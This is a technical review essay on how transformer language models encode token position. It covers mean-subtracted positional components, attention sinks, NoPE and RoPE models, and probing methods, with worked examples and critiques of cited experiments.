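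Judging by the published cosines, the positional parts are not nearly orthogonal to the context means in Llama 2. Long hidden states could be responsible here as well. If a text had two of them, or none, its context mean would point along the same line as the positional parts, and the cosine would be near 1 or −1 regardless of the ordinary tokens. A new measurement that limited the influence of long vectors would therefore test three of the four properties (the rank, the spiral and the orthogonality) at once.

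## Where does the positional part come from if none is added at the input?

BLOOM and Llama 2 receive no position vectors at the input, yet their average hidden states have a positional part in later layers. The obvious source is the causal mask, which makes the number of vectors that attention averages depend on position. That number affects the average hidden state only if the vectors differ in a way that is consistent across texts. The simplest way to create such a difference is to begin every text with the same token.

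### How a fixed first token turns a count into a signal

Take a head whose scores depend only on distance, so that a token's weight halves with each step back. Before normalisation the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The softmax divides them by their sum, which has one more term at each position:

| Position | Weight on itself | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
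| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | |
| 4 | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |

The last entry in each row is the weight on the first token: 1, 1/3, 1/7, 1/15, and in general $1/(2^t-1)$. The scores contain no information about absolute position, but the weights do, because the denominator depends on how many tokens came before.

Now suppose that every text begins with the BOS token, whose value vector is $v_B$, and that the value vectors of all other tokens average $u$ over many texts. If $w_t$ is the weight on BOS at position $t$, the head's average output there is

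$$w_t\,v_B + (1-w_t)\,u \;=\; u + w_t\,(v_B-u)$$

Subtracting the mean over positions leaves a fixed vector, $v_B-u$, multiplied by a number that changes with position. This product is a positional part, which the layer has added to the residual stream without any position vector at the input.

In the halving example the signal is almost gone by position 11, where the weight on BOS is 1/2,047. With equal scores for all tokens, $w_t=1/t$, which falls more slowly but still differs by only 0.000025 between positions 200 and 201. An attention sink does much better. If the first token's weight before normalisation is $K$ times that of each other token, then

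$$w_t = \frac{K}{K+t-1}$$

With $K=200$, the weight is 1 at position 1, 0.5 at position 201 and 0.28 at position 512. The difference between positions 200 and 201 is 50 times as large as with equal scores. Adler and colleagues found heads of this kind in GPT-2. Their attention to BOS changes smoothly with position.

This mechanism can still work when the value vector of BOS is very short, as Barbero and colleagues found it to be. With $v_B=0$, the average output is $(1-w_t)\,u$, which still depends on position because the sink takes less weight away from the other tokens at later positions.

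*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that one layer of a NoPE model can compute the exact position. In its construction, a head gives every token the same key, so the scores are equal, and only BOS has a non-zero value vector. The head therefore writes $1/t$ into one coordinate of the hidden state, and the feed-forward network converts $1/t$ into $t$. In a later layer, a query containing $(1,-t)$ and a key containing $(s,1)$ have the inner product $s-t$, so the model can also penalise distance, as ALiBi does.

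The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The same paper therefore compared the attention patterns of trained models. The NoPE model's patterns were most similar to those of a model with a trained bonus for each distance, and least similar to those of models with RoPE or absolute embeddings. This suggests that NoPE models use their position signal mainly to measure distance.

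### What happens when no token is special?

If all the tokens are the same, the causal mask has no effect on the hidden states. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) proves that a NoPE model given one repeated token produces the same output at every position. This is because attention averages identical vectors, and the result is the same whether there are five or fifty. RoPE and ALiBi make the attention weights unequal, but they don't change the values, and any weighted average of identical vectors is still the same vector. So a RoPE model's hidden states can't encode position on such an input either.

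The variety of tokens in ordinary text is not enough to produce a positional part if the head weights them equally. Dong and colleagues point out that if the first token is as varied as the rest, equal weights give an average output of $u$ at every position. They argue that trained heads avoid this because they give some tokens more weight than others.

A small example shows how weighting some tokens more than others creates a positional part. Suppose half of all tokens are nouns, a head gives each noun three times the weight of any other word, and its output is the total weight on nouns. The token at position 1 can attend only to itself, so the average output is 0.5. At position 2, the four equally likely pairs give 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, with an average of 0.63. The average rises to 0.67 at position 3 and 0.69 at position 4, and approaches 0.75 at later positions. It rises because later tokens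 can attend to more tokens, which are more likely to include a noun, but nearly four-fifths of the rise happens by position 4. Dong and colleagues simulated a similar head on 10,000 random sequences, with and without RoPE, and also found a fast rise followed by a plateau.

Normalisation can also create a positional part. Suppose each value vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 2 at right angles to it. Averaging $t$ such vectors equally keeps the shared part but shrinks the random part to about $2/\sqrt{t}$. If the next layer scales the result to length 1, the shared part has a length of 0.45 at position 1, 0.71 at position 4 and 0.89 at position 16. The average vector therefore depends on position, even though the head weighted all tokens equally and no token was special. In a real model, the token's own vector in the residual stream weakens this effect.

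Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, studied an even simpler case, a transformer with no trained weights and no feed-forward network. Each layer compares the normalised vectors directly, averages them under a causal mask and adds the result to the input. With unrelated unit vectors as input, the score in the second layer already depends on position. By their formula, the tenth token scores 0.07 with the first token and 0.11 with the ninth. The two inner products are equal before normalisation, but earlier tokens have longer vectors because they average over fewer tokens, so normalisation shrinks them more.

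This result is about pairs of tokens within a text. With zero-mean random inputs, the average hidden state is zero at every position, so the position information that Kim and colleagues found would not appear in the positional part. It would appear there if the inputs shared a fixed direction, as in the example above.

Kim and colleagues then trained a NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Its input vectors were nearly unrelated to one another. For such inputs, the theory predicts only a faint pattern in the second layer, but the actual pattern was much stronger. They attribute the difference to the trained query and key matrices, which amplify the pattern that the mask creates.

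That process is slow. Gelberg and colleagues prove that when the token vectors are nearly alike, as they are at the start of training, a NoPE model's attention stays nearly uniform and that the training signal that would change it is weak. RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between tokens from the start of training. In their comparison on 16 billion tokens, the NoPE model had a higher loss than the RoPE model throughout training.

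### From four tokens to the whole window

Dong and colleagues followed the positional part through the layers in 2024. They continued training several versions of TinyLlama on 50 billion tokens with a window of 2,048 tokens, including versions with RoPE, ALiBi and no position encoding. After the first layer, only the first four or so tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, while the others lay close together in a PCA plot. By the seventh layer, the positional vectors were spread out evenly across the whole window.

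The plot after the first layer could exaggerate the contrast if one vector is much longer than the rest. A version with window attention gives better evidence. Each token can attend only to the last 512 tokens, so information from the start of the text can travel at most one window per layer. Dong and colleagues counted a positional vector as distinct if its cosine similarity with a vector from far beyond that reach was below 0.99. After the first layer, only the vectors for the initial tokens were distinct, and each further layer added about 512. The position signal therefore spreads from the beginning of the text. Tokens that the beginning can't yet influence all have the same average surroundings, and so the same average hidden state.

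The threshold is crude because positional vectors include the global mean. If the mean is 15 times as long as the positional parts and at right angles to them, two positional vectors have a cosine above 0.99 even when their positional parts point in opposite directions. The count could therefore miss weak signals in the first layer.

A result on attention over several layers helps explain how the first tokens can influence distant ones despite RoPE, which under some conditions makes attention fall with distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that, under idealised assumptions, the influence of a token $n$ places back after $L$ layers is proportional to a product of two factors, up to constants. One decays with distance because of RoPE. The other is

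$$\binom{L-1+n}{n}$$

This is the number of routes from the earlier token to the later one, if information can stay in place or move forward at each layer. A token ten places back has one route through one layer, 11 through two and 286 through four. The previous token has four routes through four layers. Depth therefore increases the relative influence of early tokens, which partly offsets the decay.

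### What happens when the anchor is removed?

Dong and colleagues concluded that the initial tokens act as anchors for the positional vectors of later ones. To test this, they deleted parts of the first four tokens' value vectors inside attention and recomputed the positional vectors of tokens after position 256. They also ran the test on three larger RoPE models and on a NoPE model trained from scratch. These are the cosines between the old and new positional vectors:

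| Model | Whole value deleted | Positional vector deleted | Only its offset from the mean deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, NoPE | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| NoPE from scratch | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Yi-9B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In the TinyLlama models, deleting the positional vectors of tokens 4 to 256 instead had little effect, with cosines of 0.91 without position encoding and 0.99 with RoPE. Deleting the contextual remainder of the first four tokens left the cosine above 0.99 in both models. The later positions therefore depend on the part of the initial tokens' hidden states that is the same in every text.

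In the RoPE rows, deleting the first token's whole value vector does less damage than deleting only its offset. The formula for a fixed first token suggests why. If the value vector is close to zero, deleting it leaves the average output at about $(1-w_t)\,u$, which still depends on position. Deleting only the offset replaces the vector with the average value $u$, so the output becomes $w_t\,u+(1-w_t)\,u=u$ at every position and the positional signal is lost. If this inference is right, the cosine of 0.98 in Yi-9B doesn't show that the first token is unimportant, because the experiment left its attention weight in place, and that weight carries the position.

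But if a head gives the sink 80% of its attention, deleting the offset also increases its average output from $0.2u$ to $u$, five times the normal size. Perplexity rose above 1,000 in every model except Qwen, where it reached 217. The low cosines could come from this excess output as much as from a lost position signal, especially since the compared positional vectors include the global mean. Comparing the positional parts alone would be more informative.

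The NoPE rows also differ from each other. The model with a cosine of −0.18 began as a RoPE model and had to adapt to losing its position encoding, whereas the model trained from scratch had a cosine of 0.69. The converted model is probably an extreme case.

### Effects on attention

Dong and colleagues also removed positional vectors from the queries and keys. In the NoPE and RoPE versions of TinyLlama, the high attention scores of the initial tokens, known as attention sinks, dropped sharply. The NoPE model's scores also stopped declining with distance, and the RoPE model's declined less steeply. In the three larger RoPE models, the sinks disappeared too, but they report that the decline with distance remained, which would be expected if the rotations contribute to it.

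They infer that attention sinks come from positional information, but this experiment can't establish that for texts that start with BOS. The hidden state of BOS is the same in every text, so its positional vector is its entire hidden state, and removing that vector leaves nothing in the key. This would stop any token from being a sink. The result for distance is more convincing because it concerns many tokens whose hidden states vary between texts.

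Replacing the positional vectors, instead of deleting them, gives a better causal test. The NoPE version of TinyLlama fails on texts longer than its training window, with a perplexity above 1,000 on books cut to 4,096 tokens. Dong and colleagues stretched the positional vectors of positions 5 to 2,048 over about twice that range and swapped them in after the fourth layer:

$$\tilde h_{c,t} = h_{c,t} - p_t + \alpha\,\hat p_t$$

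Here $\hat p_t$ is the stretched positional vector, and $\alpha$ is a factor slightly above 1. Perplexity fell to 15.6, compared with 11.9 for the unmodified model at 2,048 tokens. The contextual remainder was unchanged, so the later layers must use the average vectors. Swapping the positional vectors in one layer was enough, which also suggests that later layers build their own positional parts from the one in that layer. In the NoPE model trained from scratch, the same method cut perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 111 to 30.

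Dong and colleagues chose the layer and the factor by how well they worked, and did not compare the stretched vectors with a control such as a single constant vector of similar size. Such a vector might also prevent the collapse by keeping the hidden states within the range seen in training. A stricter test would be to move a positional vector from position 500 to position 200 within the normal window and check whether attention moves with it.

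In another experiment, they multiplied only the scores between initial tokens and later ones by 1.2, and the positional vectors stretched by a factor of 2.38. Multiplying all the scores by 1.2 gave a similar factor, 2.56. The sink formula, $w_t=K/(K+t-1)$, predicts this stretching, because for late positions, doubling $K$ has almost the same effect as halving $t$. If the first token's score is $s$, multiplying it by 1.2 multiplies $K$ by $e^{0.2s}$, so a stretch of 2.38 implies a score of about 4.3. With a multiplier of 1.3, the stretch was 4.10, which implies a score of about 4.7. A formula for a single head can't describe a whole network exactly, but the two estimates agree fairly well.

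### Do rotary scores depend on absolute position?

Kim and colleagues found that attention scores depend on absolute position as well as distance in three RoPE models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. In their simulation without trained weights, the dependence on absolute position appeared only when they combined RoPE with a causal mask.

In June 2026, Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure how much of this dependence, which they call leakage, comes from the mask. For each head they fitted the score $\ell_{ij}$ between query position $i$ and key position $j$ with a separate constant for every distance:

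$$\ell_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon$$

They then added $i$ and $j$ as predictors and defined leakage as the increase in the share of variance explained. Once the distance is known, $i$ determines $j$, so the larger model adds only a straight-line trend with position. Leakage that rises and then falls along the text could therefore go undetected.

On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the average leakage was between 1.4% and 1.8% of the variance, although one head in Mistral-7B reached 24%. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave about the same average as natural text, so word choice isn't the cause. Ruscio and colleagues then let every token attend in both directions, without retraining. They attribute the leakage that remained to position information in the residual stream, and the part that disappeared to the softmax denominator under the causal mask.

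| | Leakage with mask | Leakage without mask | Share left overall | Share left in individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% | 50–70% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% | 15–30% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% | about 50%, rising to 85–90% |

The two sources cannot be separated as described, because both reach the scores through the residual stream. The regression uses the scores before the softmax, and a layer's softmax denominator enters only after that. The denominator can therefore affect scores only in later layers, by changing what attention writes into the residual stream. Removing the mask measures how much of the position information in the residual stream depends on the mask.

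We can check this in the first layer, where the scores come from the token embeddings, before any attention. Removing the mask can't change these scores, so the share left should be 100%. Ruscio and colleagues report about 50% for layer 0 of Mistral, and no layer of Llama or Qwen reaches 100% either. Perhaps their layer 0 already has an attention step before it, or they used the logarithm of the attention weights, which, unlike the scores, includes the softmax denominator.

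The last two columns are also inconsistent. Every layer has the same number of heads, so the overall share should be the average of the layers' shares, weighted or not, and fall within their range. In all three models it is below that range. The depth profiles, which are flat in Llama and Qwen and rise in Mistral, are therefore uncertain. Ruscio and colleagues attribute Mistral's rise to sliding-window attention, but the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, which could not have affected passages of 256 tokens.

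There is better support for a simpler finding, that leakage is concentrated in the first five query positions. It is between 0.25 and 0.31 there and falls to about 0.003 after position 200. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to the denominator, which changes fastest at the start. But the first token alone could produce the same pattern, because it is the key in five of the 15 pairs among the first five positions and in fewer than one in 200 pairs at late positions. If its scores are unusual, as an attention sink's are, the regression will show a strong position effect at the start of the text.

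Their intervention on BOS supports this. With the mask off, they replaced the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token, and leakage in the first five positions fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. They attribute the drop to the constant hidden state of BOS, which later heads can use. With the mask on, that state was identical across eight prompts at every layer they checked. But they measured the drop with the mask off, when the first token attends to the whole text and its state is no longer constant. The drop shows that an unusual token at the start contributes to leakage, but it doesn't confirm that a constant hidden state is the cause.

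The remaining 60% has no clear source. It may come from the edge of the text, which lets RoPE models recover position even without a mask, as Mannes and colleagues found in image models.

Attempts to find the position information in one place failed. Removing the single direction that best predicts position from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B cut leakage by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token cut it by 8%, and switching off 52 random heads cut it by 17%. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many directions, which is possible. But switching off random heads cut leakage more than switching off the targeted ones, so leakage may fall whenever the model is disrupted. Also, if the positional part forms a curve, removing one direction leaves most of its shape intact.

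One could separate the effect of the number of tokens attended to from that of the first token by keeping the mask and adding dummy tokens with zero value vectors, so that the softmax at every position has the same number of terms. If the dummies had typical scores, the weight on BOS would no longer depend on how many tokens came before. If a positional part remained, it would need another explanation, such as RoPE's decay with distance from the first token.

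## What does subtracting the average miss?

The average at each position contains only the shift that all texts have in common. If position rotates or shrinks the content vectors instead, its effects in different texts can cancel out in the average, so position can affect the hidden states even when the positional part is zero.

### Two position signals that average to zero

Suppose two texts have opposite content vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a model turns each of them by 90 degrees between positions 1 and 2:

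| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Context mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Text B | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Positional part | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | |

The total squared length is 4. The context means account for 2, the residual terms for the other 2, and position for none. Yet the positions are easy to tell apart, because the second number is zero at position 1 and the first is zero at position 2.

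The same cancellation happens for any rotation $R_t$ and any content vectors $x_c$ that average to zero over texts:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c R_t x_c = R_t\Big(\frac{1}{C}\sum_c x_c\Big) = 0$$

If the content vectors have a non-zero average $m$, the positional parts follow $R_t m$ and show the rotation, but only faintly when $m$ is short compared with the content vectors. RoPE rotates queries and keys in this way, so averages of the rotated queries and keys can greatly understate the effect of position on them.

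If we added two more texts, with content vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1), both positions would have the same four vectors. No method that examines one hidden state at a time could then recover the position. Detecting the rotation would require comparing the same content at both positions.

Attention can also put position into the variance of its output. If a head gives equal weight to $t$ independent value vectors $v_s$ that average to zero over texts, its output also averages to zero, but the variance of each entry shrinks with position:

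$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{t}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an entry of a single value vector. For values that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output has these properties:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Average after replacing negative outputs with zero | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

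Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found this shrinkage in a transformer with random weights and no position embeddings. It remained in a fully trained model, and they took it as a reason to do without position embeddings. The finding shows that a position signal is available in the variance, but not that the trained model uses it.

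A later layer would have to estimate the variance from a single vector. If the vector has $d$ independent, normally distributed entries, its squared length typically differs from the expected value by a fraction of $\sqrt{2/d}$. For the 64 numbers that one GPT-2 head produces, that fraction is 18%, so a squared length typical of position 200 could easily come from position 165 or 235. For 768 independent numbers, it is 5%. Ordinary text gives a weaker signal because its tokens share a topic. If a tenth of the variance is common to the whole text, the variance falls by only 4% between positions 100 and 200, instead of by half.

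*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information in these models to the similarity of nearby embeddings. Equal attention weights also produce this similarity, because the outputs at positions $t$ and $s$, where $t < s$, share $t$ value vectors. Their correlation is $\sqrt{t/s}$, which is 0.71 for positions 1 and 2 and 0.995 for positions 100 and 101. Averaging over texts separately at each position discards this correlation, because it is between two hidden states of the same text.

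The average may miss such signals for only one layer. Many feed-forward networks replace negative numbers with zero, which turns the shrinking variance into a change in the average, as the last row of the table shows. In the rotation example, the same operation gives averages of (0.5, 0) at position 1 and (0, 0.5) at position 2. A network that uses either signal in this way creates a positional part that would appear in the averages at the next layer.

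### A code that turns and shrinks

An experiment on speech sounds shows a network using position in a way that averages would miss. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied a small recurrent network that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. The network reads a word one phoneme (speech sound) at a time, updating a single state of 256 numbers, then produces the word from that state. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for every token.

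The state has to differ between /gum/ and /mug/, but a sum of fixed phoneme vectors and fixed position vectors would be the same for both, since they have the same three phonemes and the same three positions. Position therefore has to change how each phoneme contributes to the state.

Momeni and colleagues found that each new phoneme changed the state less at later positions. The changes produced by a given phoneme pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions but were nearly at right angles between distant ones. Three untrained networks of the same design showed no such decrease, so the trained network had learned it. The variance shrinkage in transformers, by contrast, is present before training.

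They then edited the state to replace one phoneme with another:

$$z' = z + \phi(p) \odot (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are vectors for the two phonemes, $\phi(p)$ is a vector that depends on the position $p$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If the edit is right, the unchanged second half of the network should produce the new word. Any vector common to all phonemes cancels in the subtraction, so the edit depends only on how position changes the differences between phonemes. The positional part is the same for every phoneme, so it can't contain these changes.

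The experiment compared several accounts of position. According to the onion hypothesis, an earlier proposal, position sets the size of a phoneme's contribution and the phoneme sets its direction. The new spiral hypothesis adds a rotation that grows with position, using the same construction as RoPE. Both edits add a vector to the state and differ only in how that vector depends on position. A third account gives each position, or each pair of neighbouring positions, its own subspace, and the edit copies that subspace from the state of another word. These are the shares of edits that produced exactly the intended word:

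| Intended word | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.0% | 17.3% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Real | 10.2% | 22.7% | 90.1% | 92.7% |

The subspace edits failed, which is strong evidence against separate slots for each position. There is weaker evidence that the spiral is better than the onion. When both the original and the intended word were real, their scores were almost the same, at 99.6% for the spiral and 99.4% for the onion. Adding the rotation to a steadily shrinking scale raised accuracy on invented words from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the onion's own scale, which also includes a linear trend, lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%.

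The rotation may also be only one of several changes that would work. Momeni and colleagues also fitted $\phi$ freely at each position but confined it to a few dimensions. With one dimension, position could change only the strength of a fixed pattern, and accuracy was 63.5%. With two, accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 72.9% for the spiral. If no word has more than 20 phonemes, the two-dimensional version needs about 550 parameters, fewer than the spiral's 896. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that position changes more than the pattern's strength. They don't show that the change is a rotation. Plots in which the fitted $\phi$ turns steadily with position are weak evidence for one, because PCA makes most gradually changing sequences look curved.

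Momeni and colleagues also looked for the shrinking in recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients. The change in response from one phoneme to the next was smaller at later positions in a word, with a rank correlation of −0.38 over 1,110 phonemes. However, the same decline would occur if all phonemes shared a response that fades after the start of a word, and an average over phonemes would detect that shared response. The data were too limited to test for a rotation.

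### What texts tend to say at each position

An average can also attribute too much to position, because it includes the effect of titles and opening phrases. Let $P(w \mid t)$ be the share of texts with token $w$ at position $t$, and $m_{w,t}$ the average hidden state in those texts. Then

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t} = \sum_w P(w \mid t)\, m_{w,t}$$

The average can change between positions because the model represents the same token differently, which changes $m_{w,t}$, or because different tokens occur there, which changes $P(w \mid t)$. Suppose 30% of the tokens at position 3 and 10% at position 300 belong to names, and name tokens lie 5 units away from other tokens in some direction. The two averages then differ by 1 unit in that direction, even if the model makes no use of position.

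Song and Zhong's measurements show how much the choice of texts can matter. At layer 8 of GPT-2, the relative norm is above 0.97 on web pages and Wikipedia articles but only 0.489 on computer code, although all three start close to 1 at the input. The model and positions are the same, so the text must cause the difference. The positional parts may be smaller on code, or code may have stronger directions unrelated to position, either of which would lower the ratio.

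Several controls go beyond choosing random tokens or random starting points. One computes $m_{w,t}$ for common tokens and averages them with the same token frequencies at every position. This removes differences in the mix of tokens, but "the" in a title may still have a different hidden state from "the" in the middle of a sentence. Another control shuffles the tokens within each text, which gives every position the same expected mix of tokens. Each text keeps its vocabulary and topic but loses its grammar.

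A stronger control is to run the same text at different positions. In GPT-2, one could give the 100 tokens after the first the position vectors for positions 2 to 101 in one run and 202 to 301 in another. The first token would stay in place because the attention sink depends on its position vector. Any difference between the hidden states of the same token must come from the position vectors. The average difference over many texts estimates the common effect of position, and the spread measures how much the effect depends on content. This comparison would also reveal a rotation that averages to zero.

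Shifting every position number by the same amount has almost no effect in a RoPE model, because attention scores depend only on the offsets between tokens. To vary position, one would have to put other text in front of the tokens, which also gives them more to attend to. Random filler, resampled for each run, would at least keep the added text from having a consistent meaning. In an image model, one can crop the same photograph at slightly different places, so that an object falls on a different patch each time. Fitting one vector for each part of the photograph and one for each patch of the grid then separates the effect of content from that of position, although the crops differ at their edges.

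### What is in the residual term?

If the effect of position varies between texts, that variation goes into the residual term, where it is mixed with information about the current token. Song and Zhong suggest a nonlinear decomposition to capture such interactions, but leave it to future work.

A first step would be to average the residual term for each token over all positions, then subtract that average. If the remainder has a consistent value for a given token at a given position, position and token interact. Measuring this takes a lot of data. In 6,400 texts, a token that makes up one in a thousand of the corpus occurs about six times at each position, so the error of its average there is about 40% of the spread. Pooling 32 neighbouring positions lowers the error to 7%, provided the interaction changes slowly with position.

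With these averages, one could compute the cosine between the vectors for the same token at different positions, as Momeni and colleagues did for phonemes. To test for a rotation, one could find the single rotation that best maps the vectors of half the tokens from one range of positions to another, then apply it to the other half. If every token changed in its own way, the rotation would not map the other half's vectors correctly. Measuring the variance of the residual term at each position would test for the shrinkage that Chi and colleagues described.

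### Variance explained and decodability

A linear probe, which predicts a token's position from a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state, might seem able to find what the average misses. But the weights of the best linear regression are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (t - \bar t)\,\text{pos}_t$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and $\bar t$ is the middle position. If all the positional parts are zero, so are the weights. A linear probe therefore misses both the rotation and the shrinking variance.

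The probe's advantage comes from $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary little. Suppose 767 coordinates have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to position, while the last has a variance of 0.01, of which position accounts for 0.009. Position then makes up about 0.001% of the total variance, but the probe explains 90% of the variation in position. Position would look negligible in a table of variance shares, although a later layer could read it easily.

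Conversely, position can explain all of a coordinate's variance without the coordinate helping a linear probe predict position. This happens if the coordinate is highest in the middle of the window and falls equally towards both ends. A classifier with a separate output for each position could still use it.

Adler and colleagues measured both how much of the variance in the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads position explains and how easily position can be decoded from those outputs. To find the variance explained, they subtracted each head's average output for the current token, then fitted the remainder with a constant and ten smooth functions of position: a straight line, a parabola, and four pairs of sine and cosine waves. This fit is a smoothed version of averaging the remainder at each position. They preferred variance explained as the more conservative measure, since a small component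 of the output can make position easy to decode while contributing little variance.

A linear probe on the output of one head in the third layer explained 56% of the variation in position, but GPT-2's position vectors accounted for at most 4% of that output's variance. For the five heads that write the second position code, the probe explained only a little more, about 67%, although the position vectors account for most of the variance in their outputs. The probe results alone would not have clearly distinguished these five heads from the other one.

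These heads also use a kind of signal that averaging detects well. In the three that attend mainly to the beginning-of-sequence token, the length of the positional output has a rank correlation of at most 0.31 with position. The coordinate along the main direction changes steadily with position, with an absolute correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. At least in these heads, GPT-2 represents position as a location along fixed directions, unlike the phoneme network, which uses a shrinking code.

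Adler and colleagues found no similar group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B, which uses RoPE. They attribute this to RoPE keeping absolute position out of the values, though that is strictly true only in the first layer.

### Sparse features and nonlinear probes

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder can detect the rotation in the two-text example. Each of its features is zero unless the hidden state points far enough in a particular direction. A feature that responds to a positive first number averages 0.5 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. Averaging the features therefore reveals a difference between the positions that disappears when we average the hidden states themselves.

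One could search GPT-2 for features that depend on position by computing each feature's average activity at every position, then repeating the calculation with the positions shuffled within each text to see how much variation arises by chance. The search could find, for example, a feature that responds to nouns only in the first 50 positions, even though that feature might barely affect the average hidden state. It would also find features that respond to titles and opening phrases, so it needs the same controls for content as the averages do.

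However, sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to capturing rotations. As a token's vector turns, different features may activate at different positions, so one continuous change may look like many unrelated features. The autoencoder can also miss part of the signal, as it did in the image models of Mannes and colleagues.

A nonlinear probe is more direct. In the two-text example, the square of the first number minus the square of the second is 1 at position 1 and −1 at position 2. A linear probe that also receives the squares and products of the entries can therefore identify the position perfectly. But 768 entries have 295,296 squares and products, so fitting this probe would require far more data than fitting an ordinary linear one. Using only the 50 strongest principal components reduces the number to 1,275, but could discard a signal in a direction with little variance.

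One can remove position from the hidden states by fitting a linear probe for it, deleting the direction the probe uses, and repeating until a new probe does no better than chance. This also deletes any content in those directions, whereas subtracting the position averages would leave that content in place. Deleting a single direction may achieve little, as Ruscio and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two-text example, the procedure would delete nothing, because the first linear probe would already do no better than chance.
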